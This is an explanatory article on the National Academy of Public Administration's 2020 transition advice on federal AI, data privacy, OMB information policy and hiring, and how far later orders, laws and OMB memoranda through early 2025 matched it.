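# The National Academy of Public Administration's advice to incoming US administrations on federal AI, 2020 to 2026

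## The Academy and its advice to new administrations before 2020

The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA, or the Academy) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that advises American governments, mainly federal agencies, on organization and management. Congress chartered it in 1984. In presidential election years, it publishes advice for the next administration. Its 2020 papers covered artificial intelligence (AI), technology modernization, data and the digital workforce, which includes federal employees with technology skills and the hiring and training that supply them. Presidents, Congress and the White House budget office have since made a good deal of policy on these subjects, and some of it resembles what the Academy recommended. It is harder to establish whether the Academy influenced that policy. The answer depends partly on what kind of organization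 the Academy is and how advice from outside government becomes policy.

### Founding, charter and funding

The Academy began because James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, lacked advisers who had designed and run complex public institutions. He could already consult the National Academy of Sciences on science and commercial firms on management. Fosler (2017), in *The First 50 Years*, a history that the Academy asked one of its former presidents to write, described how Webb used his position as president of the American Society for Public Administration to create the new body inside that society in 1967. Its first members were the society's current and past presidents, and a NASA contract helped to pay the first staff. The Academy became an independent nonprofit in 1970. A federal charter took longer because Senate rules by then required 40 co-sponsors before a committee would consider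 one. President Reagan signed the charter, *Public Law 98-257* (1984), on April 10, 1984.

The charter gives the Academy five purposes, one of which is to foresee and examine "critical emerging issues in governance". The charter, now in the U.S. Code chapter *National Academy of Public Administration*, requires the Academy to investigate and report on any subject of government when the federal government asks. The government must pay the actual expense but has no duty to act on the report. The charter does not make the Academy part of the government. Kosar (2006), in the Congressional Research Service study *Congressionally Chartered Nonprofit Organizations (“Title 36 Corporations”)*, counted some 92 organizations with such charters, including the Girl Scouts, and noted that they are not agencies of the United States. According to the service's *Title 36 Charters*, a charter of this kind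 does not by itself confer any special rights or privileges under federal law.

Any weight the advice carries comes from the people who give it. The Academy calls its elected members Fellows, and existing Fellows vote on new ones. The Academy's *2024 Annual Congressional Report* (2024) put their number at more than 1,000, including former cabinet officers, members of Congress, governors and mayors as well as scholars and executives. Most of them volunteer their time. In 1992, by Fosler's figures, 32 percent worked in universities, 24 percent in private business and only 18 percent in government, although many of the others had held government posts earlier. Fellows who move between these sectors can carry ideas between the Academy and agencies without leaving a written record, which makes influence plausible but hard to trace.

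Most of the Academy's money comes from foundation grants and contracts with federal agencies. Congress orders the agencies to sign some of these contracts. Typically, a panel of Fellows directs a study and professional staff do the research. The report is the work of the panel, not the Academy as a whole. The Academy produced 285 reports this way in its first 25 years. Some Fellows worried that it would "chase the money" and become another consulting firm, but it could seldom afford a project that no client had ordered. Election-year advice is an exception because the administration it is meant for does not yet exist and cannot commission it.

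Standing panels, which are permanent groups of Fellows on one subject, also work without waiting for a client. The Academy set up the first in 1970. Fosler acknowledged that the early panels were disappointing because they met rarely, lacked staff and money, and suffered from changes of leadership. But he credited one with having "played a role" in the mid-1970s in helping to establish the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that replaced the Civil Service Commission.

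### Transitions and the instruments of policy

A presidential transition is the handover of the executive branch from one administration to the next, and planning starts well before the vote. The Academy set out the 2016 timetable in *Strengthening public administration in a time of transition* (2016). A March 2016 law required President Obama to establish two coordinating councils by May, one for the White House and one for agency transition directors. On August 1 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing, opened offices for the two major candidates' teams of about 100 people each. The teams reviewed old organization charts, collected information on how agencies worked and what problems they had, and studied earlier transitions. Political appointees from the 2008 transition had asked for short documents instead of thick briefing books, with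 more material available if necessary.

Outside bodies write for these teams because the newcomers have little time. Federal Times noted in *NAPA report game plans next presidential transition* that a new administration often needs most of its first year to get its people in place and issue its policies. Ed DeSeve, a senior adviser to the Academy's 2016 project, told Federal News Network that from the start appointees had to both formulate the new president's policies and manage daily operations well enough to prevent disasters.

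The Academy is one of several organizations that advise new administrations. In November 2012 the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2012), a research center funded by IBM, pointed readers to reform papers from several think tanks, listing the Academy's first. In January 2016 the center and the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the federal workforce, brought together 35 current and former senior officials from both parties. In the resulting paper, the center urged the next administration to plan for technology during the transition. That October ACT-IAC, an association of government and industry technology staff, published its *2016 Presidential Transition Report* (2016) on the gap between public and private use of technology. When several organizations make similar recommendations in the same year, a policy that matches one organization's advice will probably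 match that of others too.

Advice becomes policy only when someone with authority adopts it in a form that agencies must follow. A president can do this through an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress but that a later president can revoke. A statute takes longer to pass and is harder to undo, because Congress must vote to pass or repeal it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that prepares the budget and oversees agency management, turns both into working instructions through memoranda numbered by fiscal year. In December 2014, for example, President Obama signed a law that strengthened the position of agency chief information officers, the executives in charge of an agency's technology. The following June, according to a later OMB budget document, OMB issued memorandum M-15-14, which spelled out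 these officers' role in procurement, hiring and technology budgets.

Executive orders, OMB guidance and legislation often work together. The Partnership for Public Service described how agencies carried out a May 2017 executive order on cybersecurity. With guidance from OMB, they assessed and reported their own risks and drew up plans to adopt a federal security framework. Congress was considering a technology modernization bill at the same time.

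Two other instruments mainly set priorities rather than rules. The President's Management Agenda, an administration's published plan for running the government better, is optional. *Governing for Results*, a guide for incoming officials, contrasted Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, who had formal agendas, with Obama, who began with an Open Government Initiative instead. Cross-agency priority goals, which are targets shared by several agencies, are required by law. The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 requires OMB to set them at least every four years and review progress each quarter. An adviser who wants action in the first hundred days will therefore ask for an executive order or an OMB memorandum, but needs a statute if the change is to survive the next election.

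### Election-year advice from 2000 to 2016

The Academy and the American Society for Public Administration (ASPA) first worked together on election-year memos in 2000, when their members wrote a set for the incoming president. These grew into a book, *Memos to the President*, according to The Public Manager's *Offering Institutional Insight to Government's Leaders* (2012). The two organizations revived the format for the 2012 election, this time writing for Congress as well as the president, and announced the project that July in *ASPA & NAPA Launch Memos to National Leaders* (2012). The finished volume, ASPA's *Memos to National Leaders* (2013), covered nine areas, including the budget process, government reorganization, and information technology and transparency.

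Five authors wrote the technology memos. They wanted the government to digitize every service it could, with a plan for people who could not use digital services. They said each major department should have a chief management officer who served a fixed term and oversaw the chief information officer. Large technology projects should go through a series of short, independent peer reviews, and contracts should let the government drop a failing vendor. They also wanted agencies to publish information without waiting for requests, and to adopt common identifiers for companies and places so that the public could link databases.

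Agencies were spending their security effort on long compliance checklists, so the authors asked OMB to use its existing authority to move them to continuous monitoring of a defined set of serious risks. They also asked the president for an immediate directive on what agencies must disclose. Recommendations like these are easy to check later because they specify who should act and how.

The technology memos do not mention AI. They were written with social media, smartphones, wikis and online consultation in mind. But an agency would also have to do the work they describe on data standards, security, privacy and staff training before it could use AI well.

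For 2016 the Academy ran its own 18-month project, Transition 2016. The summary of the Academy's *Transition 2016* (2016) lists four panels, which covered collaboration across boundaries, strategic foresight, evidence-based approaches, and recruitment and retention. None was a technology panel. The advice, released in July, was mostly about managers. Government Executive's *Transition Experts Bow to Congress’s Demand for Easier Discipline of Senior Execs* (2016) reported that the panels wanted OPM to count collaboration across units in annual bonuses, and OMB to set aside money for problems that involved three or more federal agencies. They also offered four options for disciplining senior executives, ranging from keeping the existing process to making executives dismissible at will. Technology was a minor part of the advice. The panels called for better use of data in managing programs,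 and FCW's *Management advice for the next administration* (2016) noted a recommendation to keep up the outgoing administration's momentum on cybersecurity.

A second set of *Memos to National Leaders* followed on November 17, 2016, nine days after the election. The National Academy of Public Administration (2016) announced 25 memos with more than 150 recommendations and suggested that the administration, Congress and observers use them as a checklist to track management improvements. The memos built on the work of the Transition 2016 panels. Kamensky (2016) wrote one of the memos, *Governing with Foresight*, with members of that project. It covers how a president could bring long-term risks into everyday decisions.

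The Academy also said in 2016 that it would review its transition project to find out who had used the information and to what effect. This was the right question, because showing that the Academy's recommendations had any influence requires evidence about their readers, not just a checklist of which ones were carried out.

### How AI entered the Academy's work

Fosler recalled that the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, one of the Academy's best-known Fellows, moved from public administration into AI in the second half of the twentieth century. The Academy itself took up AI much later. In early 2018 its board challenged the standing panels to produce more work for the public, and the Standing Panel on Technology Leadership formed an AI working group in response. Alan Shark, who had written the 2012 technology memos with four others, chaired the panel.

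The group met on March 6, 2018. *Tackling AI and Robotics at NAPA* (Shark, 2018) listed the concerns the group might take up: the ethics and accountability of algorithms, how to tell whether data are good, how to prepare government workers, and how AI might affect democracy. The article introduced AI to newcomers, using voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as examples. It dated the field back "at least 25 years", which understates its age by about 35 years. Public administrators were new to the subject, and the group first aimed to work out which questions were theirs to address.

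By that spring the work had split into three topics: AI and the future of work, AI and ethics, and AI in the public administration curriculum. The Academy announced the white papers on April 19, 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Public Administration*. Extracts in the Academy's *AI and Its Impact on Public Administration* show the direction of each paper. In the paper on work, Karen Shrum of the consulting firm Ernst & Young and Lisa Gordon of Atlanta Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, treated AI as something that continues to change how people do their jobs. Shark and a student co-author, Anders Shropshire, argued that AI had made it more urgent for schools of public administration to move from discussing how they teach technology to changing it.

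The ethics paper was the most relevant to later policy. Priscilla Regan, a professor at George Mason University, and Karl Maschino, a senior executive at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, argued that the basic ethical problem with AI is its opacity. An AI system may help decide who receives a benefit or predict which areas a storm will hit hardest, yet nobody can explain clearly how it reached its answer. Because administrators have traditionally had to give reasons for their decisions and answer for them, Regan and Maschino argued that the problem arises in every policy area, including those where no citizen's case is directly at stake. The 2020 papers would use the term "trustworthy AI" for systems reliable and explainable enough that the public could accept their use by government.

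In November 2019 AI went from one panel's interest to a priority for the whole Academy, which named "Make Government AI Ready" as one of its twelve Grand Challenges in Public Administration. Other challenges concerned data security and privacy, and the renewal of the public service. The Academy later described the twelve as a roadmap to the biggest problems government would face in the 2020s. It published its AI agenda paper in August 2020.

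### Federal AI policy in 2019

By then the federal government already had an AI policy. On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI. The White House summarized it as five lines of effort:

- more investment in AI research
- wider access to federal data and computing resources for AI
- technical standards for AI
- an American workforce with AI skills
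- engagement with international allies

Congress later wrote these lines into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The order came eighteen months before the AI agenda paper, so the Academy cannot have been the original source of later policies on research money, data, standards or skills that only continued what the order had begun.

The order mainly dealt with the country's position in AI. The White House turned to agencies' own use of the technology that September, at a summit where more than 175 leaders and experts from government, industry and universities compared practices and discussed how to build a federal AI workforce. GSA launched an AI Center of Excellence the same month to speed up adoption, and soon afterwards a community of practice, a network in which agency staff could share what they had learned. One pilot project from the summit, at the Department of Health and Human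 Services, led GSA to start helping other agencies use AI to review their regulations. These efforts gave agencies practical help with using AI, but none of the order's five lines dealt with how agencies should choose, test or explain the systems they used.

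## What the 2020 papers recommended

The Academy prepared its advice for 2021 through the Election 2020 project, in which each working group of Fellows took up one of the Grand Challenges. The groups wrote for the next administration, "whether reelected or newly elected", and focused on what it could do early. The federal technology news site MeriTalk reported that the project began on June 23, 2020, and that the Academy planned to publish a new paper every Wednesday that summer. Nearly 100 Fellows had contributed by October 29, when the Academy announced the complete series (National Academy of Public Administration, 2020). The Academy also collected the papers in a single volume, which opens with *Protecting Elections and Enhancing Participation* (National Academy of Public Administration, 2020).

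Each paper gives its own group's advice. One is about AI, and three others cover subjects that affect how agencies use it: data privacy and security, information management at OMB, and federal hiring.

### The AI agenda paper and its picture of AI

Alan Shark chaired the AI group, which had five other members. James Hendler was a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Theresa Pardo directed a center on technology in government at the University at Albany. Kaye Husbands Fealing, of Georgia Tech, had been a program director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. Erik Bergrud was a former president of the American Society for Public Administration, and Doug Robinson ran the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). The NSF, the society and NASCIO all appear in the paper.

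*Election 2020* (Shark, Bergrud and colleagues, 2020) announced the National Academy of Public Administration's paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on August 25, and Georgia Tech also lists it as an August publication. A later Academy page, *Thoughts from Our Fellows* (2021), gives the date as November, which must be a mistake. The date matters because the White House issued an order on agencies' own use of AI in December 2020, and advice from August had more time to reach the people drafting it.

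The group thought American government was only beginning to use AI. Its examples were chatbots that answered citizens' questions and software that looked for security threats, odd database entries, or waste and abuse. The group borrowed a scheme of three "waves" from the Government Accountability Office. First-wave systems, such as online tax forms, follow rules written by experts. Second-wave systems, such as voice recognition, learn from data. A third-wave system would also understand context and explain itself, but the accountability office placed even the most complex systems of the day in the second wave. An appendix describes AI at NSF, where staff used language software to suggest reviewers for grant proposals and to catch reviewers' conflicts of interest. The paper came out two years before ChatGPT, and the systems it describes mostly sort, flag and predict.

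The group listed ten questions that policymakers would have to consider. They included when a system counts as explainable, how agencies should choose between incompatible ideas of fairness, and which risks are acceptable. Another was whether government may use a system that nobody can explain if its results significantly affect people. The group did not answer these questions, so an official deciding in 2021 whether to approve software for judging benefit claims would have found no test in the paper to apply.

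### The five themes

The first theme was **trustworthy AI**. The group cited a 2019 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which most Americans thought AI needed careful management. It argued that without public trust, people might reject useful products and government decisions could lose their legitimacy. NSF had also warned that researchers had limited ability to analyze AI systems' decisions. The group therefore called for a single, recognized federal entity to study the long-range social, cultural and political effects of trustworthy AI. Companies and agencies could go to it for guidance or bring it problems to solve. The entity seems to have been meant as an advisory body, since the group gave it no power to approve or stop anything. The group also wanted the AI research institutes that NSF already funded to connect their work to public policy.

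On **ethics and bias**, the group observed that there were plenty of ethical frameworks but that AI developers rarely put them into practice. It wanted the government to commit to principles such as those in the American Society for Public Administration's code of ethics, and to work on ethics training with the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing. It also wanted every department and agency to be required to implement an ethical framework. The model was the Defense Department, which in February 2020 had adopted five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A requirement is stronger than a statement of principles, but the group did not explain what an agency would have to do differently to comply, which was the weakness it had found in existing frameworks.

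The same theme included the paper's most restrictive proposal, a moratorium on facial recognition. The group made it in a sentence that also called for research on eliminating racial bias in AI, which suggests that the moratorium was meant to last until the research succeeded. But the group did not specify an end point, or whether the moratorium would cover only federal agencies or also local police and private companies. A president could have stopped most federal use by executive order, but a nationwide moratorium would have needed legislation.

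The third theme was **cooperation between levels of government**. The group asked for a body of federal, state and local officials to write a comprehensive AI strategy. It supported the idea with a survey of state chief information officers, 72 percent of whom said they had no policy on the responsible use of AI. The group concluded that the federal government should share good practices for governing AI, because much the same ones would work at every level. In the same survey, 78 percent chose cybersecurity as the area where AI could make the most measurable improvement. States could not match private salaries for security experts, so the group wanted federal agencies to share whatever AI defenses they developed. It also proposed using federal program money to encourage states to adopt AI, for example to detect fraud in unemployment insurance, which had become a problem that year.

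The survey gave weaker support to the last part of the strategy, on staff, as only 27 percent of the officers called a lack of skills a significant barrier. The AI group reported that NASCIO considered old computer systems the hardest obstacle because they could not handle the volume of data AI needs, but none of the group's recommendations dealt with replacing them. The group also warned that governments might have to change how they budget for and buy technology, but it made no recommendation on purchasing.

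**Research** was the fourth theme. The group wanted more of the government's AI research to be unclassified so that the public could use the results, and asked for spending on this research to rise by at least 50 percent. It gave no base year or dollar amount. The target was modest for at least one agency. By the group's own figures, NSF was spending about $500 million a year on AI, and the 2021 budget request would have raised this by 74 percent, to $868 million. The group also asked for wider public access to federal data, repeating an instruction in Executive Order 13859.

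The other two research recommendations, to protect individual privacy and to "remove biases from programming", set goals without giving a method for reaching them. The second is also too narrow. The group had explained earlier in the paper that biased data produce biased results, and correcting the program alone will not help when the data are biased.

For the fifth theme, an **AI-ready workforce**, the group reasoned that lawmakers and senior managers would make major decisions about AI over the next decade and needed the skills to make them well. It recommended direct funding for AI skills in the federal workforce, including money to train faculty, researchers and graduate students. The other three recommendations concerned people who do AI research and development. They called for agencies to draw on many disciplines, for studies of how many researchers the country needed, and for incentives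 for teams that combined computer scientists with economists, linguists, philosophers and others. The group recommended much less for the caseworkers and contracting officers who would use or buy AI.

Shark seems to have changed his mind about part of this. In November 2021 he told the National Academy of Public Administration that universities had failed to meet the need for training in AI and technology leadership. He now thought governments should develop their own programs, set the requirements and invite competitive bids. Hendler said on the same occasion that leaders should first educate themselves and their staffs about what AI cannot do, since vendors could otherwise sell them products that were not AI.

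### How usable the AI advice was

A new appointee needs to know who should act, with what money or authority, and by when. The table lists every recommendation in the AI agenda paper, with the four parts of the intergovernmental strategy shown separately.

| Recommendation | Specifics the group gave |
|---|---|
| Create a single federal entity for trustworthy AI | None on its location, powers or budget |
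| Use existing research investments to produce guidance | NSF's AI institutes |
| Commit the whole government to ethical principles | American Society for Public Administration code, as an example |
| Bring industry guidance into ethics training | Association for Computing Machinery, as partner |
| Require ethical frameworks in every agency | Defense Department principles, as a model |
| Suspend facial recognition and research racial bias | None on scope or duration |
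| Share AI governance practices with states and localities | None |
| Share AI tools for cybersecurity | None |
| Encourage state and local adoption of AI | Federal program funding; fraud detection, as an example |
| Close gaps in the workforce at all levels | AI Scholarship for Service Act, a Senate bill (S. 3901) |
| Open more federal data to the public | None |
| Spend more on unclassified AI research | At least 50 percent |
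| Protect individual privacy | None |
| Remove bias from programming | None |
| Fund AI skills in the federal workforce | Groups to train, but no sum |
| Draw on AI researchers from many disciplines | None |
| Study the need for AI researchers | Sectors to cover: universities, government and industry |
| Reward multidisciplinary teams | Disciplines to include |

None of the recommendations has a deadline, and only one names a bill. The requirement for ethical frameworks was the easiest to act on, because a model already existed and an executive order or OMB memorandum could have imposed it without new legislation. The scholarship bill was also a clear request, but only Congress could enact it. The advice to protect privacy and share good practices was so broad that almost any administration could claim to have followed it. Later policy would probably match that advice even if no one in government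 had read it.

### Data privacy and security

The data group published its paper four weeks before the AI group. It came out on July 28 and was to go to both parties' transition teams, according to George Washington University's *Dr. Toreges chairs NAPA Grand Challenges committee report* (2020). Costis Toregas, who directed the university's cybersecurity policy institute, chaired the group. Hendler also belonged to this group, as did Priscilla Regan, who had co-written the Academy's 2019 paper on AI ethics.

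The National Academy of Public Administration's *Data Privacy and Security* (2020) does not discuss AI. The group was worried about attacks like those in the summer of 2019, when criminals disrupted the governments of Baltimore, Albany, Laredo and 22 small Texas towns and demanded ransoms. The pandemic added a new problem, because tracing the virus could mean tracking people's movements.

Its main proposal was a pair of presidential commissions, one on privacy and security and the other on the cybersecurity and privacy workforce. The president would appoint 15 to 20 members to each within 30 days of taking office and give them a 60-day roadmap, and agencies would lend them staff. The detailed instructions were not entirely consistent. In one place the group reserved the main seats on the privacy commission for senior officials and corporate executives, and would admit academics only after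 a first meeting had settled the agenda. Later it asked for experts in law, human rights and risk management, among other fields. It also hoped the commission would lead a "long-term dialogue" with the American people, although the roadmap covered only 60 days.

The group asked the administration to work with Congress on a comprehensive national privacy law. The United States had no general federal law on how companies collect and sell people's online data. The European Union's rules had taken effect in 2018, and California had passed its own law that year. The group thought businesses would face an unworkable patchwork of laws if other states followed. More than 50 chief executives had made a similar appeal to Congress in September 2019. The group wanted strong enforcement, having seen Europe's difficulties with it, but did not address whether a federal law should override state laws, which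 would be a central question for any bill intended to prevent a patchwork.

On cybersecurity, the data group mostly endorsed work by others. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body created by Congress, had issued 75 recommendations in March 2020, including a national cyber director confirmed by the Senate, a stronger Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and new committees in both houses of Congress. The commission had also drafted some of the bills. Adopting the whole list gave a new administration a practical program, but made the group's own influence almost impossible to separate from the commission's.

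On modernization, the data group advised continuing and accelerating the existing cross-agency priority goal for information technology. That goal covered the outdated systems and slow purchasing that the AI group had noticed but not addressed. The data group also wanted the administration to revisit the Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy, a pilot that gave hands-on cybersecurity training to federal employees from outside information technology. Two cohorts had completed it, and the evaluation was still under way. Within 90 days, OMB was to direct agencies to include in their performance goals what their privacy officers were doing to strengthen protection.

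### A new information official at OMB

A separate task force of eleven Fellows who had all worked at OMB examined how OMB managed information and found that responsibility was scattered. The office that handled technology had more than 100 people, while the chief statistician of the United States had a staff of five. The task force argued that technologies such as AI and facial recognition needed clear policies, but OMB had no single point for coordinating them with the rest of the White House.

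The task force recommended an assistant director for information policy, who would report to the OMB director and have a small career staff. Creating the position would require neither a new law nor a formal reorganization. Within the first 100 days, the official would arrange a joint White House memorandum to agencies on information policy. The task force also wanted to continue the Federal Data Strategy, a plan begun under President Trump for making better use of government data.

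This proposal was much easier to act on than the AI group's request for a single federal entity, because it specified the post's title, its place in the hierarchy and an early assignment. The two proposals partly overlapped, and neither group explained how they would fit together.

### Hiring and digital skills

The public service group published its paper in *Election 2020* on August 18 (Neal, Aberbach and colleagues, 2020). Jeff Neal, a former head of personnel at the Department of Homeland Security, chaired the group. The group expected automation, particularly AI, to eliminate some federal jobs and change all the others. The government already had trouble hiring cybersecurity specialists, and it employed twice as many people over 60 as under 30.

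The group blamed the federal hiring process in general. The pay system dated from 1949. Most agencies screened applicants with self-rating questionnaires, and applicants openly admitted to lying on them. Many jobs required security clearances for employees who never saw classified information, which could delay hiring by a year or more. The group estimated that at least half of the necessary changes needed no legislation. It asked for an executive order on the first day of the term directing OPM to allow simplified hiring wherever the law permitted. It also wanted agencies to replace the questionnaires within a year with better tests chosen by a joint committee of personnel and technology chiefs. Terry Gerton, the Academy's president, told Federal News Network on election day that the aim was to move OPM from policing compliance toward managing talent.

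These changes would have made it easier to hire all staff, including data scientists. The group also wanted OPM to offer flexibility for particular occupations, which could have included technologists. It set no target for hiring technologists and proposed no program to teach existing staff about AI.

### The advice after the election

On November 16 the National Academy of Public Administration (2020) announced that the public service group had drafted the executive order it wanted. No other recommendation in these four papers reached a president so nearly ready to sign. The draft was also more partisan in effect than the August paper. According to *Proposed Executive Order for Biden Would ‘Reinvigorate’ Federal Workforce*, it would have rescinded several of President Trump's directives and raised OPM to Cabinet level.

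In December 2020, Shark presented the AI group's advice to the incoming Biden administration in Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence in Government and the Presidential Transition*. He urged the new administration to build on Trump's 2019 executive order, and he trusted career managers to carry the work from one administration to the next, as they traditionally had. He sometimes overstated the case for AI, crediting the quick arrival of COVID-19 vaccines to its analysis of the virus's DNA, although the virus carries its genes in RNA.

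Shark covered all five themes but left out the moratorium on facial recognition, the group's only call to stop using a technology. MeriTalk's earlier summary of the paper had also left it out, as did the Academy's own summary a year later. Shark also replaced the mandatory ethical frameworks with a demonstration of the government's "commitment" to ethical principles.

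## Federal policy from December 2020 to January 2025 compared with the 2020 advice

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, on December 3, 2020, 14 weeks after the AI agenda paper came out. Congress then passed several laws on AI, and an order by President Biden in 2023 led to the strictest rules of the period. Much of this policy at least partly matches the 2020 recommendations, but some of the matching policies are older than them.

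### Rules for agencies' own AI

The AI group had asked the government to commit to ethical principles and require every agency to implement an ethical framework. Executive Order 13960, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, did both for most civilian agencies. It set nine principles that agencies must follow when they design, develop, buy or use AI. Under these principles, a system's benefits must "significantly outweigh the risks", and its operations and results must be "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate". Agencies must also test their systems regularly and be able to shut down any that do not work as intended. The order exempted defense and national security systems, research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

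The order also gave each agency 30 days to name a responsible official, and then required it to prepare an AI inventory, a yearly list of the purposes for which it used or planned to use AI. Within 120 days of finishing the list, the agency needed a plan to correct or retire any system that broke the principles. The Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had reported a total of about 1,200 uses, but only five had supplied complete information.

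The AI in Government Act became law later in December 2020. It gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, a deadline OMB missed by about two and a half years. It also required OPM to identify the skills needed for AI jobs. The bill was older than the Academy's paper, and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2020) mentioned it before the election as legislation Kamala Harris had proposed as a senator.

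OMB finally issued the guidance in March 2024, after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The guidance, memorandum M-24-10, required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, a senior official who promotes the use of AI and manages its risks. It also set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. AI affected rights if an agency relied mainly on its output for a decision with serious consequences for someone, such as whether to grant a benefit. Before using either kind of system, an agency had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have someone independent review it. Staff then had to monitor it. If the system affected rights, the agency also had to check for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. From December 1, 2024, agencies had to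 stop using systems that did not meet these requirements, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

These rules went well beyond the 2020 advice. The AI group had left open whether agencies could use systems that nobody can explain in important decisions about people. OMB in effect allowed this, but only under conditions. The group had also made no recommendation on purchasing. In Memorandum M-24-18, of September 2024, OMB told agencies to manage AI risks through their contracts and avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.

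### Facial recognition, research money and skills

The government never adopted the moratorium on facial recognition. Members of Congress had introduced a bill for one in June 2020, two months before the AI group's paper, but it did not pass. On January 1, 2021, Congress enacted the *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) as part of the annual defense bill. The act instead created a subcommittee to advise the president on AI in law enforcement, including whether official use of facial recognition "should be subject to additional oversight, controls, and limitations". M-24-10 later let agencies use facial recognition to identify people in law enforcement if they followed the minimum practices. *Managing Technological Changes* (2021), a follow-up by staff of the National Academy of Public Administration, listed twelve cities that had banned police use of facial recognition, including San Francisco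 and Boston.

The proposed 50 percent increase in unclassified AI research is harder to check because the group gave no base year. McLaughlin (2020), in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*, put the cost of the original House bill at nearly $6.5 billion over five years for research, education and standards. The final act authorized $868 million for NSF's AI work in fiscal 2021. This exceeded the 50 percent target for that one agency but only equaled the budget request the group had already cited. An authorization also only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money separately. Reported spending on non-defense AI research rose after 2020, but the totals depend on what agencies count as AI.

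The AI Training Act of October 2022 required OMB to set up training for employees who buy and manage technology, whom the AI group had largely overlooked. Executive Order 14110 added a campaign to hire AI specialists. The table compares the AI recommendations with the main orders, laws and memoranda up to January 2025.

| AI recommendation | Outcome | Main policy |
|---|---|---|
| Single federal entity for trustworthy AI | Partial match | National AI Initiative Office and advisory committee, with narrower roles |
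| Guidance from existing research investments | Partial match | Support for AI institutes and research on ethics |
| Government-wide ethical principles | Match | Executive Order 13960 |
| Industry guidance in ethics training | No clear match | Training rules gave no role to the Association for Computing Machinery |
| Ethical frameworks in every agency | Match for most civilian agencies | Executive Order 13960 and M-24-10 |
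| Facial recognition moratorium and research on racial bias | Moratorium not adopted; partial match on research | Conditions on use; federal research on bias |
| Share governance practices with states and localities | Partial match | Guidance on AI in benefit programs under Executive Order 14110 |
| Share AI tools for cybersecurity | No clear match | Trials in federal systems |
| Encourage state and local adoption | No clear match | No general funding program |
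| Close workforce gaps at all levels | Partial match | AI scholarships authorized in 2022 |
| Open more federal data | Match | Continuation of earlier policy |
| Spend at least 50 percent more on unclassified research | Partial match | Higher authorization for NSF |
| Protect individual privacy | Partial match | Principles and agency reviews, but no general law |
| Remove bias from programming | Partial match | Discrimination checks in M-24-10 |
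| Fund AI skills in the federal workforce | Partial match | AI Training Act and the hiring campaign |
| Draw on many disciplines and reward mixed teams | Match | Interdisciplinary research in the National AI Initiative Act |
| Study the need for AI researchers | Partial match | Study of AI's effects on the whole workforce |

### Data, modernization and hiring

The data group had urged the next administration to carry out the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations. By the Academy's count, the defense act of January 2021 included 25 of them, one of which created the position of National Cyber Director. The Senate confirmed the first director, Chris Inglis, that June. The commission deserves the credit, since the data group had only endorsed its recommendations.

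The group had also wanted faster modernization of federal technology. In March 2021 Congress gave $1 billion to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies to replace old systems. Biden had asked for $9 billion after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers entered federal networks through a software supplier. Executive Order 14028 followed on May 12, days after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. It required agencies to encrypt data and adopt multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks explain the timing of both measures better than the Academy's general request does.

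Congress did not pass a national privacy law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. One of the main disputes was whether it should override state laws such as California's, a question the data group had not addressed. Another proposal stalled in 2024.

The public service group had drafted an order for the president to sign on his first day. Biden revoked several of Trump's workforce directives within days of taking office, as the draft proposed, but did not issue the broad order on simplified hiring. In June 2020, two months before the group's paper, Trump had ordered agencies to rely less on self-rating questionnaires, and Congress passed a similar requirement in December 2024.

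| Data, technology or workforce recommendation | Outcome | Main policy |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on privacy and security | Not adopted | None |
| Commission on the cybersecurity and privacy workforce | Not adopted | A workforce strategy from the National Cyber Director's office in 2023 |
| National privacy law | Not adopted | Bills in 2022 and 2024 failed |
| Solarium Commission recommendations | Partial match | 25 in the defense act |
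| Faster technology modernization | Match | $1 billion for the fund |
| Cybersecurity retraining | Partial match | OMB data science pilot |
| Privacy work in agency performance goals within 90 days | No clear match | None |
| Assistant director for information policy at OMB | Not adopted | None |
| Continue the Federal Data Strategy | Partial match | Action plan for 2021 |
| First-day order on simplified hiring | Not adopted | A narrower workforce order |
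| Replace self-rating questionnaires | Match | Trump's 2020 order and the 2024 law |

### The Academy's own comparison

The National Academy of Public Administration made its own comparison in the 2021 follow-up, which its three staff authors described as a work in progress. The comparison was not independent, as *Protecting and Advancing Democracy* (2020), the Academy's collected edition of the 2020 papers, lists two of the three, Joe Mitchell and James Higgins, as staff for both the AI and the data groups.

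The staff wrote that Executive Order 13960 and the new National AI Advisory Committee "follow the recommendations" of the AI group on a federal entity, ethical frameworks and partnerships between levels of government. The order clearly matches the request for frameworks. The claim about partnerships is much weaker, because the order applies only to federal agencies and the committee advises the president.

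Some of the data comparisons are also generous. The staff counted an OMB data science program as a match for the retraining advice, but the news article they cited is dated August 5, 2020, only eight days after the data group's paper. They connected the proposed workforce commission with a planned federal framework for secure technology supply chains, although that framework is for building secure products and does not supply or train workers.

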